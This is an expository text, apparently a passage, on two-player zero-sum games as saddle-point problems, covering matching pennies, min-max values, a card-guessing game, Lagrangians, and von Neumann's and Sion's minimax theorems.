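# Two-player zero-sum games as saddle-point problems

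## What a two-player zero-sum game is and what counts as a solution

A two-player zero-sum game is a mathematical model in which two players each make a choice, the two choices together determine a result, and whatever one player gains the other loses. Because the gain and loss cancel, a single function describes the game, which one player tries to minimize and the other tries to maximize. A solution is a pair of choices, called a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

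### Actions, payoffs and strategies

The standard small example is matching pennies. Two players each have a penny and show heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. One player, the maximiser, takes both pennies if they match, and the other, the minimiser, takes both if they differ. Heads and tails are the players' *actions*. The *payoff function* f assigns a number to each pair of actions, which here is the amount the minimiser pays the maximiser.

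| | Minimiser shows heads | Minimiser shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximiser shows heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Maximiser shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

A negative entry means the maximiser pays the minimiser. Any game with finitely many actions for each player can be written as a table like this, a matrix A whose entry a_ij is the payment to the maximiser when the maximiser chooses row i and the minimiser chooses column j.

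Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, point out that "constant-sum" would be a more accurate name than "zero-sum". If the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number c, subtracting c from one player's payoffs makes the sum zero without changing either player's preferences. The restriction to two players matters more, because any game can be made zero-sum by adding a player who affects nobody and whose payoff is the negative of the others' total.

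A *pure strategy* is a single action. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions: the player fixes the probabilities and lets a random device pick. The actions with positive probability form the strategy's *support*. Write x for the minimiser's list of probabilities and y for the maximiser's. The players draw independently, so row i meets column j with probability y_i x_j, and the average payment, the *expected payoff*, is

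f(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_j y_i a_ij x_j = yᵀAx.

In matching pennies one number per player is enough. If the minimiser shows heads with probability p and the maximiser with probability q, the four terms of the sum collapse to

f(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Judging a gamble by its average payoff is an assumption that can fail when payoffs are in dollars. Few people would swap a sure 999,999 dollars for an even chance of two million or nothing. Shoham and Leyton-Brown therefore measure payoffs in utility, a scale on which a person prefers the gamble with the higher average. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy six consistency axioms. A game that is zero-sum in dollars need not be zero-sum in utility, though the difference hardly matters when the stakes are a penny.

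The graph of the expected payoff f against p is a straight line when q is fixed, and so is its graph against q when p is fixed. A function that is linear in each player's variable in this way is *bilinear*. A function is *convex* if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never goes below the graph, and *concave* if the segment never goes above it. A straight line is both convex and concave, so every bilinear payoff is *convex-concave*, meaning convex in the minimiser's variable x for each fixed y and concave in the maximiser's variable y for each fixed x.

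The *gradient* of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. In matching pennies, the slope in p is 2(2q − 1). When the maximiser favours heads (q > ½), this slope is positive, so the minimiser lowers the expected payment by reducing p, which means showing tails more often. The slope in q is 2(2p − 1), so the maximiser raises the expected payment by moving towards whichever side the minimiser favours.

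### What a player can guarantee

Each player's best choice depends on what the other chooses, but neither knows the other's choice. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how von Neumann dealt with this problem in 1928. He supposed, against the rules of the game, that one player's choice was known to the opponent, and asked what payoff that player could still guarantee.

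Let the minimiser go first. For each x, the maximiser answers with the y that makes f(x, y) largest, and the minimiser, foreseeing this, picks the x for which that largest payment is as small as possible. The result is the *min-max value*,

min over x of max over y of f(x, y),

which is the least the minimiser can be sure of paying at most. If the maximiser goes first instead, the same reasoning gives the *max-min value*,

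max over y of min over x of f(x, y),

the most the maximiser can be sure of receiving at least. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, calls these two guarantees the players' security levels.

In matching pennies with only pure strategies, whoever goes first loses. If the minimiser commits first, the maximiser matches the choice and the payment is 1, so the min-max value is 1. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser picks the opposite side and the payment is −1, so the max-min value is −1. Each player therefore does two pennies better by going second than by going first.

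In no game can the gap run the other way. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, give a proof that takes two lines. Pick any choices x̄ and ȳ. The smallest payment against ȳ is no more than the payment at (x̄, ȳ), which in turn is no more than the largest payment against x̄:

min over x of f(x, ȳ) ≤ f(x̄, ȳ) ≤ max over y of f(x̄, y).

The left end does not involve x̄ and the right end does not involve ȳ, so the inequality between the two ends survives when the maximiser picks the best ȳ for the left and the minimiser picks the best x̄ for the right. Hence

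max-min ≤ min-max.

The argument assumes nothing about f except that the minima and maxima exist. It restates the fact that a player is never worse off for seeing the opponent's choice before making their own.

Mixing closes the gap between the min-max and max-min values in matching pennies. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* presents it as a way for players to enlarge their options without breaking the rules. Each player may now choose a random device, and the expected payoff replaces the payoff. If the minimiser has to announce p, the probability of playing heads, the maximiser replies with heads when p is above ½ and tails when it is below, and gets an expected payoff of |2p − 1|. The minimiser makes this as small as possible with p = ½, so the min-max value falls from 1 to 0. If the maximiser instead has to announce a probability q of playing heads, the maximiser is sure of an expected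 payoff of −|2q − 1|. This is largest at q = ½, so the max-min value is also 0.

In this calculation, the first player reveals the probability but not the result of the coin flip, which stays hidden until both players have chosen. If the minimiser had to reveal the result as well, mixing would achieve nothing. The second player does not need to mix, because the expected payoff of any mixture against a known x is an average of the payoffs of the actions in it, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them.

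Karlin and Peres (2015) treat this kind of guarantee as central in *Game Theory, Alive*. Even when each player knows the other's strategy, the first can secure an expected gain of at least some amount, and the second can limit the expected loss to that same amount. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that such an amount exists for every matrix game if the players may use mixed strategies. For other payoff functions, the two values agree only under conditions on f and on the sets of allowed choices.

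### Saddle points, the value and Nash equilibria

When the min-max and max-min values are equal, the common number is the *value* of the game. The value of matching pennies is 0. It describes the outcome but not how to reach it, and for that one needs a pair of strategies. A *saddle point* is a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every allowed x and y.

The left inequality means that the maximiser cannot raise the payment by moving away from y* while the minimiser stays at x*, and the right one means that the minimiser cannot lower it by moving away from x* while the maximiser stays at y*. The name comes from a saddle, which curves up in one direction and down in the other, so a saddle point is in general not a minimum of f.

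None of the four cells of the pennies table is a saddle point. When the coins match, the minimiser would do better by showing the other side, and when they differ, the maximiser would. If the players can mix, p = q = ½ is a saddle point, because f(½, q) and f(p, ½) are zero for all q and p, so both inequalities hold with equality. It is the only one. If either probability is not ½, the other player's only best reply is a pure action, and the only best reply to that is also pure. The pair would therefore have to be a cell of the table, and none of those is a saddle point.

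A saddle point exists exactly when the min-max and max-min values are equal and each player has a strategy that achieves their value. At a saddle point (x*, y*), the minimiser's strategy x* keeps f at or below f(x*, y*) whatever the maximiser plays, so the min-max value is at most f(x*, y*). Likewise, the maximiser's strategy y* keeps f at or above f(x*, y*), so the max-min value is at least f(x*, y*). Max-min cannot exceed min-max, so all three are equal. Osborne and Rubinstein also prove the converse. Suppose both values equal v, and x* and y* achieve them. Then f(x*, y) ≤ v for every y and f(x, y*) ≥ v for every x. Setting y = y* in the first inequality and x = x* in the second gives f(x*, y*) = v, so the two inequalities together say that (x*, y*) is a saddle point.

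The saddle points of a two-player zero-sum game are the same pairs of strategies as its Nash equilibria. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, introduced the equilibrium as a generalisation of the zero-sum solution. He defined it, for any number of players, as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy maximises that player's own payoff while the others keep theirs fixed. In a zero-sum game the maximiser's payoff is f and the minimiser's is −f, so the two equilibrium conditions are the two saddle inequalities.

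Kjeldsen notes that some critics have found the solution too defensive, since it describes the best a player can do in the worst case. Matching pennies partly supports this criticism. If the minimiser shows heads 70 per cent of the time, a maximiser who plays the saddle strategy still averages zero, while one who notices the habit and always shows heads averages 0.4 of a penny per round. But a maximiser who always shows heads will lose a penny every round to an opponent who notices and always shows tails. The saddle strategy requires no assumption about how the opponent will play, which is more useful in some situations than in others.

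### Where the idea came from

The French mathematician Émile Borel was the first to try to build a general theory of games, in a series of notes that began in 1921. They covered both pure and mixed strategies. He studied symmetric games, in which both players have the same options, and asked whether a player could always find a mixture that secured an even chance of winning whatever the opponent did. He calculated that this was possible with three pure strategies but expected it to be impossible with more. By 1923 he had found that it was also possible with five and thought it probably was with seven, but he still expected it to be impossible with larger numbers. In 1926 he left the question open.

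Historians disagree about why Borel doubted it. Luca Dell'Aglio links the doubt to Borel's interest in psychology and the idea that the player who better observes the opponent must have an edge. Kjeldsen is not persuaded, because better observation does not help against the strategies Borel was calculating. She thinks instead that Borel looked at one player's mixture at a time, whereas von Neumann treated both players' choices together and so encountered the min-max and max-min values side by side. Borel's published calculations seem to support her explanation.

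Von Neumann presented his result in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. His proof already used the term "saddle point" (*Sattelpunkt*). He wrote that he had worked independently and learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the printer's proofs. The theorem reached a wide audience through *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, his 1944 book with Morgenstern.

Textbooks now derive the theorem quickly, either from the theory of linear inequalities or from a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a map from a set into itself leaves some point unmoved. Kjeldsen went through von Neumann's 1928 proof step by step and found no mention of fixed points and no system of inequalities to solve, although Forgó writes that the proof used a fixed-point theorem. A modern reader can extract a fixed point from its last stage, but von Neumann did not describe it that way. In a 1937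 paper on a growing economy, he did use an extension of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a saddle point exists, and he remarked that this solved the old game problem in a new way. He also called the link between games and his system of inequalities odd, which suggests that he had not known about it since 1928.

Borel's student Jean Ville gave the first proof of the minimax theorem by way of inequalities in 1938. Morgenstern found it by chance in a library, and he and von Neumann adopted a similar approach for their book. The theorem's connection to inequalities became part of a dispute over priority in 1953. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel had founded game theory. He said that von Neumann's theorem followed easily from results on inequalities older than either man's work, and that von Neumann had "simply entered an open door". Von Neumann replied that the connection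 had been far from obvious at the time, and that he had seen nothing worth publishing until he had the theorem.

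## Writing a game as a min-max problem

Matching pennies is given as a table of payments, but other games are given as a set of rules, or as problems that do not look like games. We can apply the definitions of value and saddle point only after writing such a game as a payoff function f and two sets of allowed choices, which takes five steps.

1. List what each player can choose. If the game has several moves, one choice is a complete plan for all of them.
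2. Check that the two players' payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome.
3. Fix the sign, so that f is the amount the minimiser pays the maximiser.
4. Fix the set X of allowed x and the set Y of allowed y.
5. Write the problem as min over x in X of max over y in Y of f(x, y).

*Games and Duality*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, uses chess to show how much a plan must contain. A plan for White names a move for every position that might arise and every history of play that might lead to it. A plan for White and a plan for Black together determine the result. If White is the minimiser, f is −1 when White wins, 1 when Black wins and 0 for a draw. This formulation is correct but impractical, because nobody could write the plans down. Poker works the same way, except that f must be an average over the possible deals. Raghavan adds that reducing a game to a single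 choice of plans can lose information about the original game.

Step 2 applies to every possible outcome. Runestone Academy's *Introduction to Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* describes five poker players who each bring $100 to the table. Together they always hold $500, no matter who wins each hand. With two players the total is $200, and subtracting $100 from the amount each player holds makes the sum zero. If the casino took a fee from each pot, the total would depend on how many hands they played, and the game would fail the test.

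### The outer functions

The formula in step 5 contains one optimisation problem inside another. Solving the inner problem for each x gives the *outer function*

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y),

which is the most the minimiser might have to pay after choosing x. Its counterpart for the maximiser is

ψ(y) = min over x of f(x, y),

the least the maximiser might receive after choosing y. The min-max value is the smallest value of φ, and the max-min value is the largest value of ψ. Each player therefore has an ordinary optimisation problem in their own variable alone. Evaluating φ at any one x already gives an upper limit on the min-max value, and evaluating ψ at any one y gives a lower limit on the max-min value.

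The order of min and max shows which player knows the other's choice. In "min over x of max over y", we solve the inner problem separately for each x, so y may depend on x but not the reverse. If the max is written first, x may depend on y instead.

The outer function φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) can be less smooth than the payoff f. In an example from the University of Waterloo's *Minimax*, the payoff is f(x, y) = xy, where x is any number and y lies between −1 and 1. The maximiser's best reply is y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative, so φ(x) = |x|. The payoff has no corners, but φ has one at its minimum, x = 0, so setting the slope of φ to zero would not find that minimum.

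The same example shows why step 4 matters. Since x can be any number, the minimiser can make xy as low as they like whenever y is not zero, so ψ(y) is −∞ except at y = 0. If x also had to lie between −1 and 1, ψ(y) would be −|y|. The value is 0 in both versions, but a maximiser who chooses y slightly away from 0 risks an unlimited loss when x is unbounded and a loss of at most |y| when it is bounded.

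### A card-guessing game

Raghavan takes a small example from the mathematician Melvin Dresher. One player, the hider, picks one of three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3. The other player, the guesser, tries to name it. After each guess the hider says whether it was too high, too low or correct, and play stops at the correct guess. The guesser then pays the hider one unit for each guess, including the correct one. The guesser is the minimiser and the hider is the maximiser.

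The hider has three choices, one for each card. The guesser needs a plan that covers every answer the hider might give. Naming a number that earlier answers have ruled out only wastes a guess, so five sensible plans remain:

- a: guess 1, then 2, then 3;
- b: guess 1, then 3, then 2;
- c: guess 2, then 3 if 2 was too low, or 1 if it was too high;
- d: guess 3, then 1, then 2;
- e: guess 3, then 2, then 1.

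If the guesser starts with 2, there is only one plan, because either answer identifies the card. Starting with 1 or 3 may leave two candidates, which the guesser can try in either order. The payoff table lists the number of guesses for each card and plan.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Card 2** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Card 3** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

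In pure strategies, φ is the largest entry in each column, which is 2 for plan c and 3 for plans a, b, d and e. The guesser therefore picks c, and the min-max value is 2. A hider who knows that the guesser will follow plan c picks card 1 or 3, which forces a second guess. The function ψ is the smallest entry in each row, which is 1 for every card because a guesser who knows the card names it on the first guess. The max-min value is therefore 1. Since the two values differ, no cell of the table is a saddle point.

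If the players can mix, the result is a new game called the *mixed extension*. The guesser now picks five probabilities x_a, …, x_e and the hider picks three probabilities y_1, y_2, y_3. Each list must be non-negative and add up to 1, and these conditions define the sets X and Y. For a given x, the expected number of guesses for each card is

card 1: x_a + x_b + 2x_c + 2x_d + 3x_e

card 2: 2x_a + 3x_b + x_c + 3x_d + 2x_e

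card 3: 3x_a + 2x_b + 2x_c + x_d + x_e.

The payoff f(x, y) is y_1 times the first line plus y_2 times the second plus y_3 times the third. Each term is a number times one of the hider's probabilities times one of the guesser's, so f is bilinear, meaning it is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. The formula assumes that the players draw independently. If they coordinated their draws, the probability of a cell would no longer be the product y_i x_j.

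In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2023) writes φ(x) for any matrix game as the largest of these row payoffs, or equivalently the smallest number v that none of them exceeds. The inner maximisation over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to comparing three numbers. Similarly, ψ(y) is the smallest of five column payoffs.

Mixing improves both players' guarantees. If the hider picks each card with probability ⅓, plan c costs the guesser 5/3 on average and every other plan costs 2, so the hider guarantees an expected payoff of 5/3, compared with only 1 from a known card. If the guesser uses c with probability ⅔ and b and d with probability ⅙ each, the three row payoffs are 11/6, 5/3 and 11/6, so the expected cost is at most 11/6, down from 2. The value of the game therefore lies between 5/3 and 11/6, and it is 9/5.

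The mixed value of a matrix game lies between its pure max-min and min-max values. Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, note that these bounds are typically very loose when the matrix entries are random. The pure values of such a game are therefore a poor guide to what players who can mix will achieve.

### Problems with no visible opponent

A constrained minimisation problem also has a min-max form. Take the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, whose answer is plainly x = 1. Rewrite the constraint as 1 − x ≤ 0, multiply the left side by a number λ ≥ 0 and add it to the objective:

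L(x, λ) = x² + λ(1 − x).

This is the *Lagrangian* of the problem, and λ is its *multiplier*. Treat L as a payoff function in which the minimiser chooses any real number x and the maximiser chooses any λ ≥ 0. If x is below 1, the bracket is positive and the maximiser can make L as large as they like by raising λ. If x is at least 1, the bracket is zero or negative, and λ = 0 is a best reply. Hence

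φ(x) = x² if x ≥ 1, and φ(x) = +∞ otherwise.

Minimising φ is the original problem, with an infinite penalty in place of the constraint. For the maximiser's side, the slope of L in x is 2x − λ, so the minimiser's best reply to λ is x = λ/2. Substituting this gives

ψ(λ) = λ − λ²/4,

which has its maximum of 1 at λ = 2. The best reply to λ = 2 is x = 1, where φ is also 1. To confirm that (1, 2) is a saddle point, note that L(1, λ) = 1 for every λ, so the maximiser gains nothing by moving, and that L(x, 2) = (x − 1)² + 1, which is never less than 1. The value is 1. Neither player randomises, because x and λ are themselves points on a continuous scale.

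*Games and Duality* explains the two players in terms of a market. Suppose a firm has to deliver one unit of a good, and making x units costs it x² dollars. It may buy any shortfall, or sell any surplus, at a price of λ dollars per unit. Then L(x, λ) is its net cost. The minimiser is the firm, and the maximiser is a market that sets the price least favourable to the firm. At a price of 1 the firm makes half a unit and buys the other half, and at a price of 3 it makes one and a half units and sells the extra half. Its net cost is ¾ in both cases. At a price of 2 its cheapest choice is to make exactly one unit, so it meets the original constraint without being required to.

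The correspondence is general. Rockafellar, in *A General Correspondence Between Dual Minimax Problems and Convex Programs*, places it at the centre of the theory of Lagrange multipliers and uses infinite values to build constraints into a function. However, according to *Games and Duality*, a constrained problem that is not convex may have no multiplier for which the minimiser's best reply solves the original problem.

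Computer scientists use the matrix form to study randomised algorithms through Yao's principle, named after Andrew Yao. The minimiser chooses an algorithm, the maximiser chooses an input, and the table entry is the number of steps the algorithm takes on that input. A mixed strategy for the minimiser is a randomised algorithm, and one for the maximiser is a probability distribution over inputs. Cosson and Massoulié state that the worst-case performance of the best randomised algorithm equals the performance of the best deterministic algorithm on the worst distribution of inputs. So if every deterministic algorithm takes at least a certain number of steps on average over some distribution, every randomised algorithm has at least that expected number of steps on its worst input. In the card game, for example, no plan averages fewer than 5/3 guesses when all three cards are equally likely, so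 every randomised method needs at least 5/3 guesses on average for some card. Yao first applied the principle in 1977, to algorithms that test whether a graph has a perfect matching, meaning a way to pair off all its nodes along its edges. He proved that any randomised test has to make a number of probes that grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of nodes.

### Changing the payoffs without changing the game

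A modeller often has some freedom in choosing the numbers in the table. Von Stengel shows that adding a constant α to every entry of A adds α to yᵀAx, because the probabilities in each mixture add up to 1. Best replies and optimal strategies stay the same, and the value changes by α. For example, if the guesser paid only for wrong guesses, every entry would fall by 1 and the value would fall from 9/5 to 4/5. Multiplying every entry by a positive number c, for instance to change currency, multiplies f by c. The inequalities that define a saddle point still hold, and the value is also multiplied by c. A negative c reverses the inequalities and so swaps the players' roles.

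Other changes can alter the optimal strategies even if they keep the cells in the same order. If the guesser paid the square of the number of guesses, the entries 1, 2 and 3 would become 1, 4 and 9. Plan c would remain the guesser's best pure choice, but the hider's optimal probability for the middle card would drop from 1/5 to 3/19, because the payment for three guesses would rise much more than the payment for two.

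The same two operations, adding a constant and scaling by a positive number, give a more general test for step 2. Players may measure their payoffs in different units, so a game can be zero-sum in substance without the listed payoffs adding up to a constant. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, call a game *adversarial* if the players always rank any two strategy pairs in opposite order. They proved that a bilinear game is adversarial exactly when the payoffs u₁ and u₂ satisfy

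u₂ = −αu₁ + β, with α > 0.

Rescaling one player's payoff then makes the sum zero. The modeller can find α and β from two cells with different values of u₁, then check the remaining cells against the formula. Game theorists had relied on the result at least since R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook. In 2009, Ilan Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou complained that nobody had published a proof, and supplied one for finite games. Khan and his co-authors extended the result to all bilinear games on convex sets.

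The theorem requires the two players to rank mixed strategies, as well as pure ones, in opposite orders. Khan and colleagues point out that a game can be adversarial in pure strategies but not in mixed ones.

### Common mistakes

That mistake is easiest to make when the payoff is money. *zero sum is a misnomer*, an online essay, gives the example of theft, which is zero-sum in resources but need not be zero-sum in utility. In the card game, suppose both players dislike risk. The hider assigns utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 to receiving 1, 2 and 3 units, and the guesser assigns utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 to paying them. They still rank the three payments in opposite order, but the utilities add up to 1, 1.2 and 1. Both players prefer a certain payment of 2 to an even chance of 1 or 3, which is worth only 0.5 to each, and no single function f can describe this shared preference.

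By the formula above, a game between two risk-averse players cannot be zero-sum in utility if the table contains three or more different sums of money. The formula makes one player's utility a mirror image of the other's, so if one dislikes risk, the other must like it to a matching degree. Matching pennies can still be zero-sum because it has only two possible payments, and a suitable α and β can always match two numbers. In *The Role of Attitude Toward Risk in Strictly Competitive Decision-Making Situations*, Eliashberg and Winkler (1978) studied two-by-two games that are zero-sum in money and whose players have exponential utility functions. They examined how these functions affect the strategies and the expected amounts of money, and which combinations of utilities keep the game zero-sum.

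A simpler mistake is to exchange min and max. In the card game, the max-min number of guesses in pure strategies is 1, but no plan guarantees success in one guess. A related mistake is to solve the min-max problem and treat the inner player's best reply as that player's optimal strategy. In matching pennies, always showing heads is one of the maximiser's best replies to the minimiser's even mixture, but it guarantees only −1. To find an optimal strategy for the maximiser, one has to maximise ψ.

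The last mistake concerns step 4. *Games and Duality* defines a saddle point over a product set X × Y, so every allowed x can be paired with every allowed y. Suppose instead that the players share a budget of 1. The minimiser takes x and the maximiser takes y, both between 0 and 1, with x + y ≤ 1, and the payment is y − x. If the minimiser goes first, they take the whole budget and the payment is −1. If the maximiser goes first, the payment is 1. The max-min value is now larger than the min-max value, which is impossible when the sets are independent. The usual proof of that impossibility compares both values with f(x̄, ȳ), where x̄ and ȳ are chosen separately, and here that pair may exceed the budget.

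When infinite penalties enforce a shared budget, the value of the game can depend on which player they penalise. Suppose each player may take any amount from 0 to 1, whatever the other takes. If f is +∞ whenever the two amounts together exceed the budget, only the minimiser has reason to avoid a breach, and the value of the game is 1. If f is −∞ there, only the maximiser has reason to avoid one, and the value is −1. The modeller has to find out from the rules which player a breach penalises. Letting each player's allowed choices depend on the other's choice leads to a different kind of problem, which can be much harder to solve when f is not convex-concave.

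## Establishing that a saddle point exists

A game has a saddle point when its max-min and min-max values are equal and each player has a strategy that guarantees that value. Several theorems show that this holds if f, X and Y have certain properties, which one can check without solving the game.

### Von Neumann's theorem for matrix games

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers every game with finitely many actions for each player. If A is the payoff matrix, and X and Y are the players' sets of mixed strategies, then

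min over x in X of max over y in Y of yᵀAx = max over y in Y of min over x in X of yᵀAx,

and each player has a strategy that achieves this common value. Every matrix game therefore has a saddle point in mixed strategies.

Von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from linear programming duality and also reproduces a half-page proof by Lynn Loomis, which he thinks textbooks should adopt. The proof is by induction on the total number of rows and columns.

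Let v be the min-max value and x a strategy that achieves it, and let u be the max-min value and y a strategy that achieves it. Such strategies exist because the outer functions φ and ψ are continuous, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum and a maximum. Write (Ax)_i for the expected payment when the maximiser plays row i against x, and (yᵀA)_j for the expected payment when the minimiser plays column j against y. Then

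(Ax)_i ≤ v for every row i, and (yᵀA)_j ≥ u for every column j.

Averaging the row payments with the probabilities in y, and the column payments with those in x, gives

u ≤ yᵀAx ≤ v.

It remains to show that u = v. If the matrix has a single entry, both numbers equal that entry. Otherwise, assume that the theorem holds for every matrix with fewer rows and columns in total, and suppose that u < v. Since yᵀAx cannot equal both u and v, either some entry of Ax is less than v or some entry of yᵀA is greater than u. Suppose that (Ax)_k < v for some row k. The argument for a column is the same with the players' roles exchanged.

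Deleting row k leaves at least one row, because v is the largest row payoff and so some other row attains it. By assumption, the smaller game has a value v̄, and the minimiser has a strategy x̄ that holds every remaining row to at most v̄. Taking an option away from the maximiser cannot raise either guarantee, so v̄ ≤ v and v̄ ≤ u.

In fact v̄ = v. If v̄ were less than v, the minimiser could play x̄ with a small probability ε and x the rest of the time. The expected payoff in each remaining row would then be at most (1 − ε)v + εv̄, which is less than v. In row k it would be (1 − ε)(Ax)_k + ε(Ax̄)_k, which is also less than v for small enough ε because (Ax)_k < v. The expected payoff would then be less than v in every row, which is impossible because v is the least the minimiser can guarantee. So v = v̄ ≤ u, which contradicts u < v and completes the proof.

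The card-guessing game illustrates the deletions. The hider's optimal mixture picks cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Against this mixture, the guesser's expected loss is 9/5 with plans b, c and d, and 2 with plans a and e. Deleting a and then e leaves the value at 9/5. In the remaining three-by-three game, the guesser can play b, c and d with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which makes the expected loss 9/5 for every card. The proof does not give a way to find these strategies, because it starts from an optimal x and y at every stage.

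### Sion's theorem

Many games have a continuous range of actions and a payoff that is not bilinear. The standard theorem for them comes from Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*. Let X be a non-empty compact convex set and Y a non-empty convex set, and suppose that

- for each y, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x;
- for each x, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

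Then

min over x in X of sup over y in Y of f(x, y) = sup over y in Y of min over x in X of f(x, y).

The *supremum*, sup, is the smallest number that f does not exceed, and the *infimum*, inf, is the largest number that f does not fall below. f need not reach either one. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. In ordinary n-dimensional space, a set is *compact* if it is bounded and contains its boundary. The theorem also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces that have a suitable notion of limit.

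A function of x is *quasi-convex* if, for every number c, the points where it is at most c form a convex set. It is *quasi-concave* if the same is true of the points where it is at least c. Every convex function is quasi-convex, but x³ is quasi-convex without being convex. A sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. For example, x³ and −x are both quasi-convex, but x³ − x is at most 0 only when x ≤ −1 or 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and these points do not form a convex set. The property therefore has to hold for the whole payoff, not just for each of its terms.

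A *lower semicontinuous* function can jump down at a point but not up, so its value there never exceeds the limit of its values nearby. An *upper semicontinuous* function can only jump up, and a continuous function is both lower and upper semicontinuous.

When the rounds of a matrix game take different lengths of time, the payoff is not convex-concave but meets these conditions. Let B be a matrix of positive durations, and let f(x, y) = yᵀAx / yᵀBx be the expected payment divided by the expected duration. For fixed y, f is at most c exactly when yᵀ(A − cB)x ≤ 0. This condition is linear in x, so the x that satisfy it form a convex set. The same argument works for y. Loomis proved directly that these ratios have a saddle point, and the matrix theorem is the case where every entry of B is 1.

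Sion first proved the theorem for two compact sets, by contradiction. Suppose that a number c lies strictly between the max-min and min-max values. Then for every x there is some y with f(x, y) > c. For each y, the set of x that satisfy this inequality is open, because f is lower semicontinuous in x. Since X is compact, finitely many of these sets cover it, so a finite list of y's contains a suitable y for every x. Similarly, a finite list of x's contains, for every y, some x with f(x, y) < c. Sion removed entries from the two lists in turn until he could remove no more. He then used a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz about sets that cover a simplex, which is a triangle or its counterpart in another dimension, to find two points. One is an average x₀ of the listed x's with f(x₀, y) > c for every listed y, and the other is an average y₀ of the listed y's with f(x, y₀) < c for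 every listed x. Quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity extend these inequalities from the listed points to their averages, so f(x₀, y₀) would be both above and below c.

If only X is compact, the finite list of y's still exists. Replacing Y with the set of all averages of that list gives a smaller game in which both sets are compact, and that case is already proved.

Earlier proofs either separated two convex sets with a plane, which requires convexity, or applied a fixed-point theorem, which requires continuity, and Sion's hypotheses guarantee neither. Simons writes in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs* that mathematicians believed for some time that proving Sion's theorem required Brouwer's fixed-point theorem or the closely related covering theorem that Sion used. Ghouila-Houri showed in 1966 that a simple combinatorial property of convex sets was enough, and Komiya gave another very simple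 proof in 1988.

A payoff that is convex-concave, rather than only quasi-convex and quasi-concave, needs less continuity. Peck and Dulmage proved in 1957 that if X is compact, lower semicontinuity in x is then enough, with no continuity required in y. Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, derived this theorem and many others from von Neumann's matrix theorem, using only elementary facts about compact sets. They note that von Neumann's 1928 paper already covered continuous quasi-convex and quasi-concave payoffs on simplices. They suggest that most authors credit him only with the matrix case because his book with Morgenstern contains nothing more general.

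### Equal values without a saddle point

When only X is compact, Sion's theorem gives equal values and an optimal strategy for the minimiser, but not necessarily one for the maximiser. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026), a paper on optimal transport that applies the theorem, explains why the minimiser has one. The outer function φ(x) = sup_y f(x, y) is a supremum of lower semicontinuous functions, so it is also lower semicontinuous and has a minimum on the compact set X. If Y is also compact, the outer function ψ has a maximum for the same reason, and the two optimal strategies form a saddle point.

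Mathlib, a mathematics library for the proof language Lean, contains the two conclusions of Sion's theorem as separate, computer-checked theorems. The one on equal values assumes that one set is compact, and the one on saddle points assumes that both are.

Suppose the minimiser picks any x ≥ 0, the maximiser picks any y between 0 and 1, and the payment is e^(−x) whatever y is. This payoff is continuous, convex in x and, being constant in y, concave in y. The maximiser's set [0, 1] is compact, so the theorem applies with the players' roles exchanged, and the upper and lower values are both 0. But the minimiser can always lower the payment by choosing a larger x, so there is no saddle point.

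The lack of a saddle point matters little here, since x = 7 already brings the payment below 0.001. Holzman (2023) points out in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* that when the values are equal and finite, each player can guarantee the value to within any ε > 0. An *ε-equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) cite Tijs's result in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* that a two-player zero-sum game has a value exactly when it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

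### How each hypothesis can fail

The payoff f(x, y) = x + y, with x and y any real numbers, is continuous and linear in each variable, but neither set is bounded. The min-max value is +∞ because the maximiser can make the payment as large as they like whatever x the minimiser picks. Similarly, the max-min value is −∞, so neither player can guarantee a finite bound on the payment. If x is restricted to [0, 1], both values are +∞, so they are equal, as Sion's theorem requires, but not finite.

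Matching pennies has no saddle point in pure strategies because the strategy sets are not convex. Each player has only two separate points to choose from, and the max-min and min-max values are −1 and 1.

For a payoff that fails only in its shape, let both players pick a number between 0 and 1, and let the payment be f(x, y) = (x − y)². The minimiser wants to be close to the maximiser's number, and the maximiser wants to be far away. The sets are compact and convex and f is continuous, but it is convex in both variables. If the minimiser goes first, the maximiser answers with whichever end of the interval is further away, so

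φ(x) = max(x², (1 − x)²).

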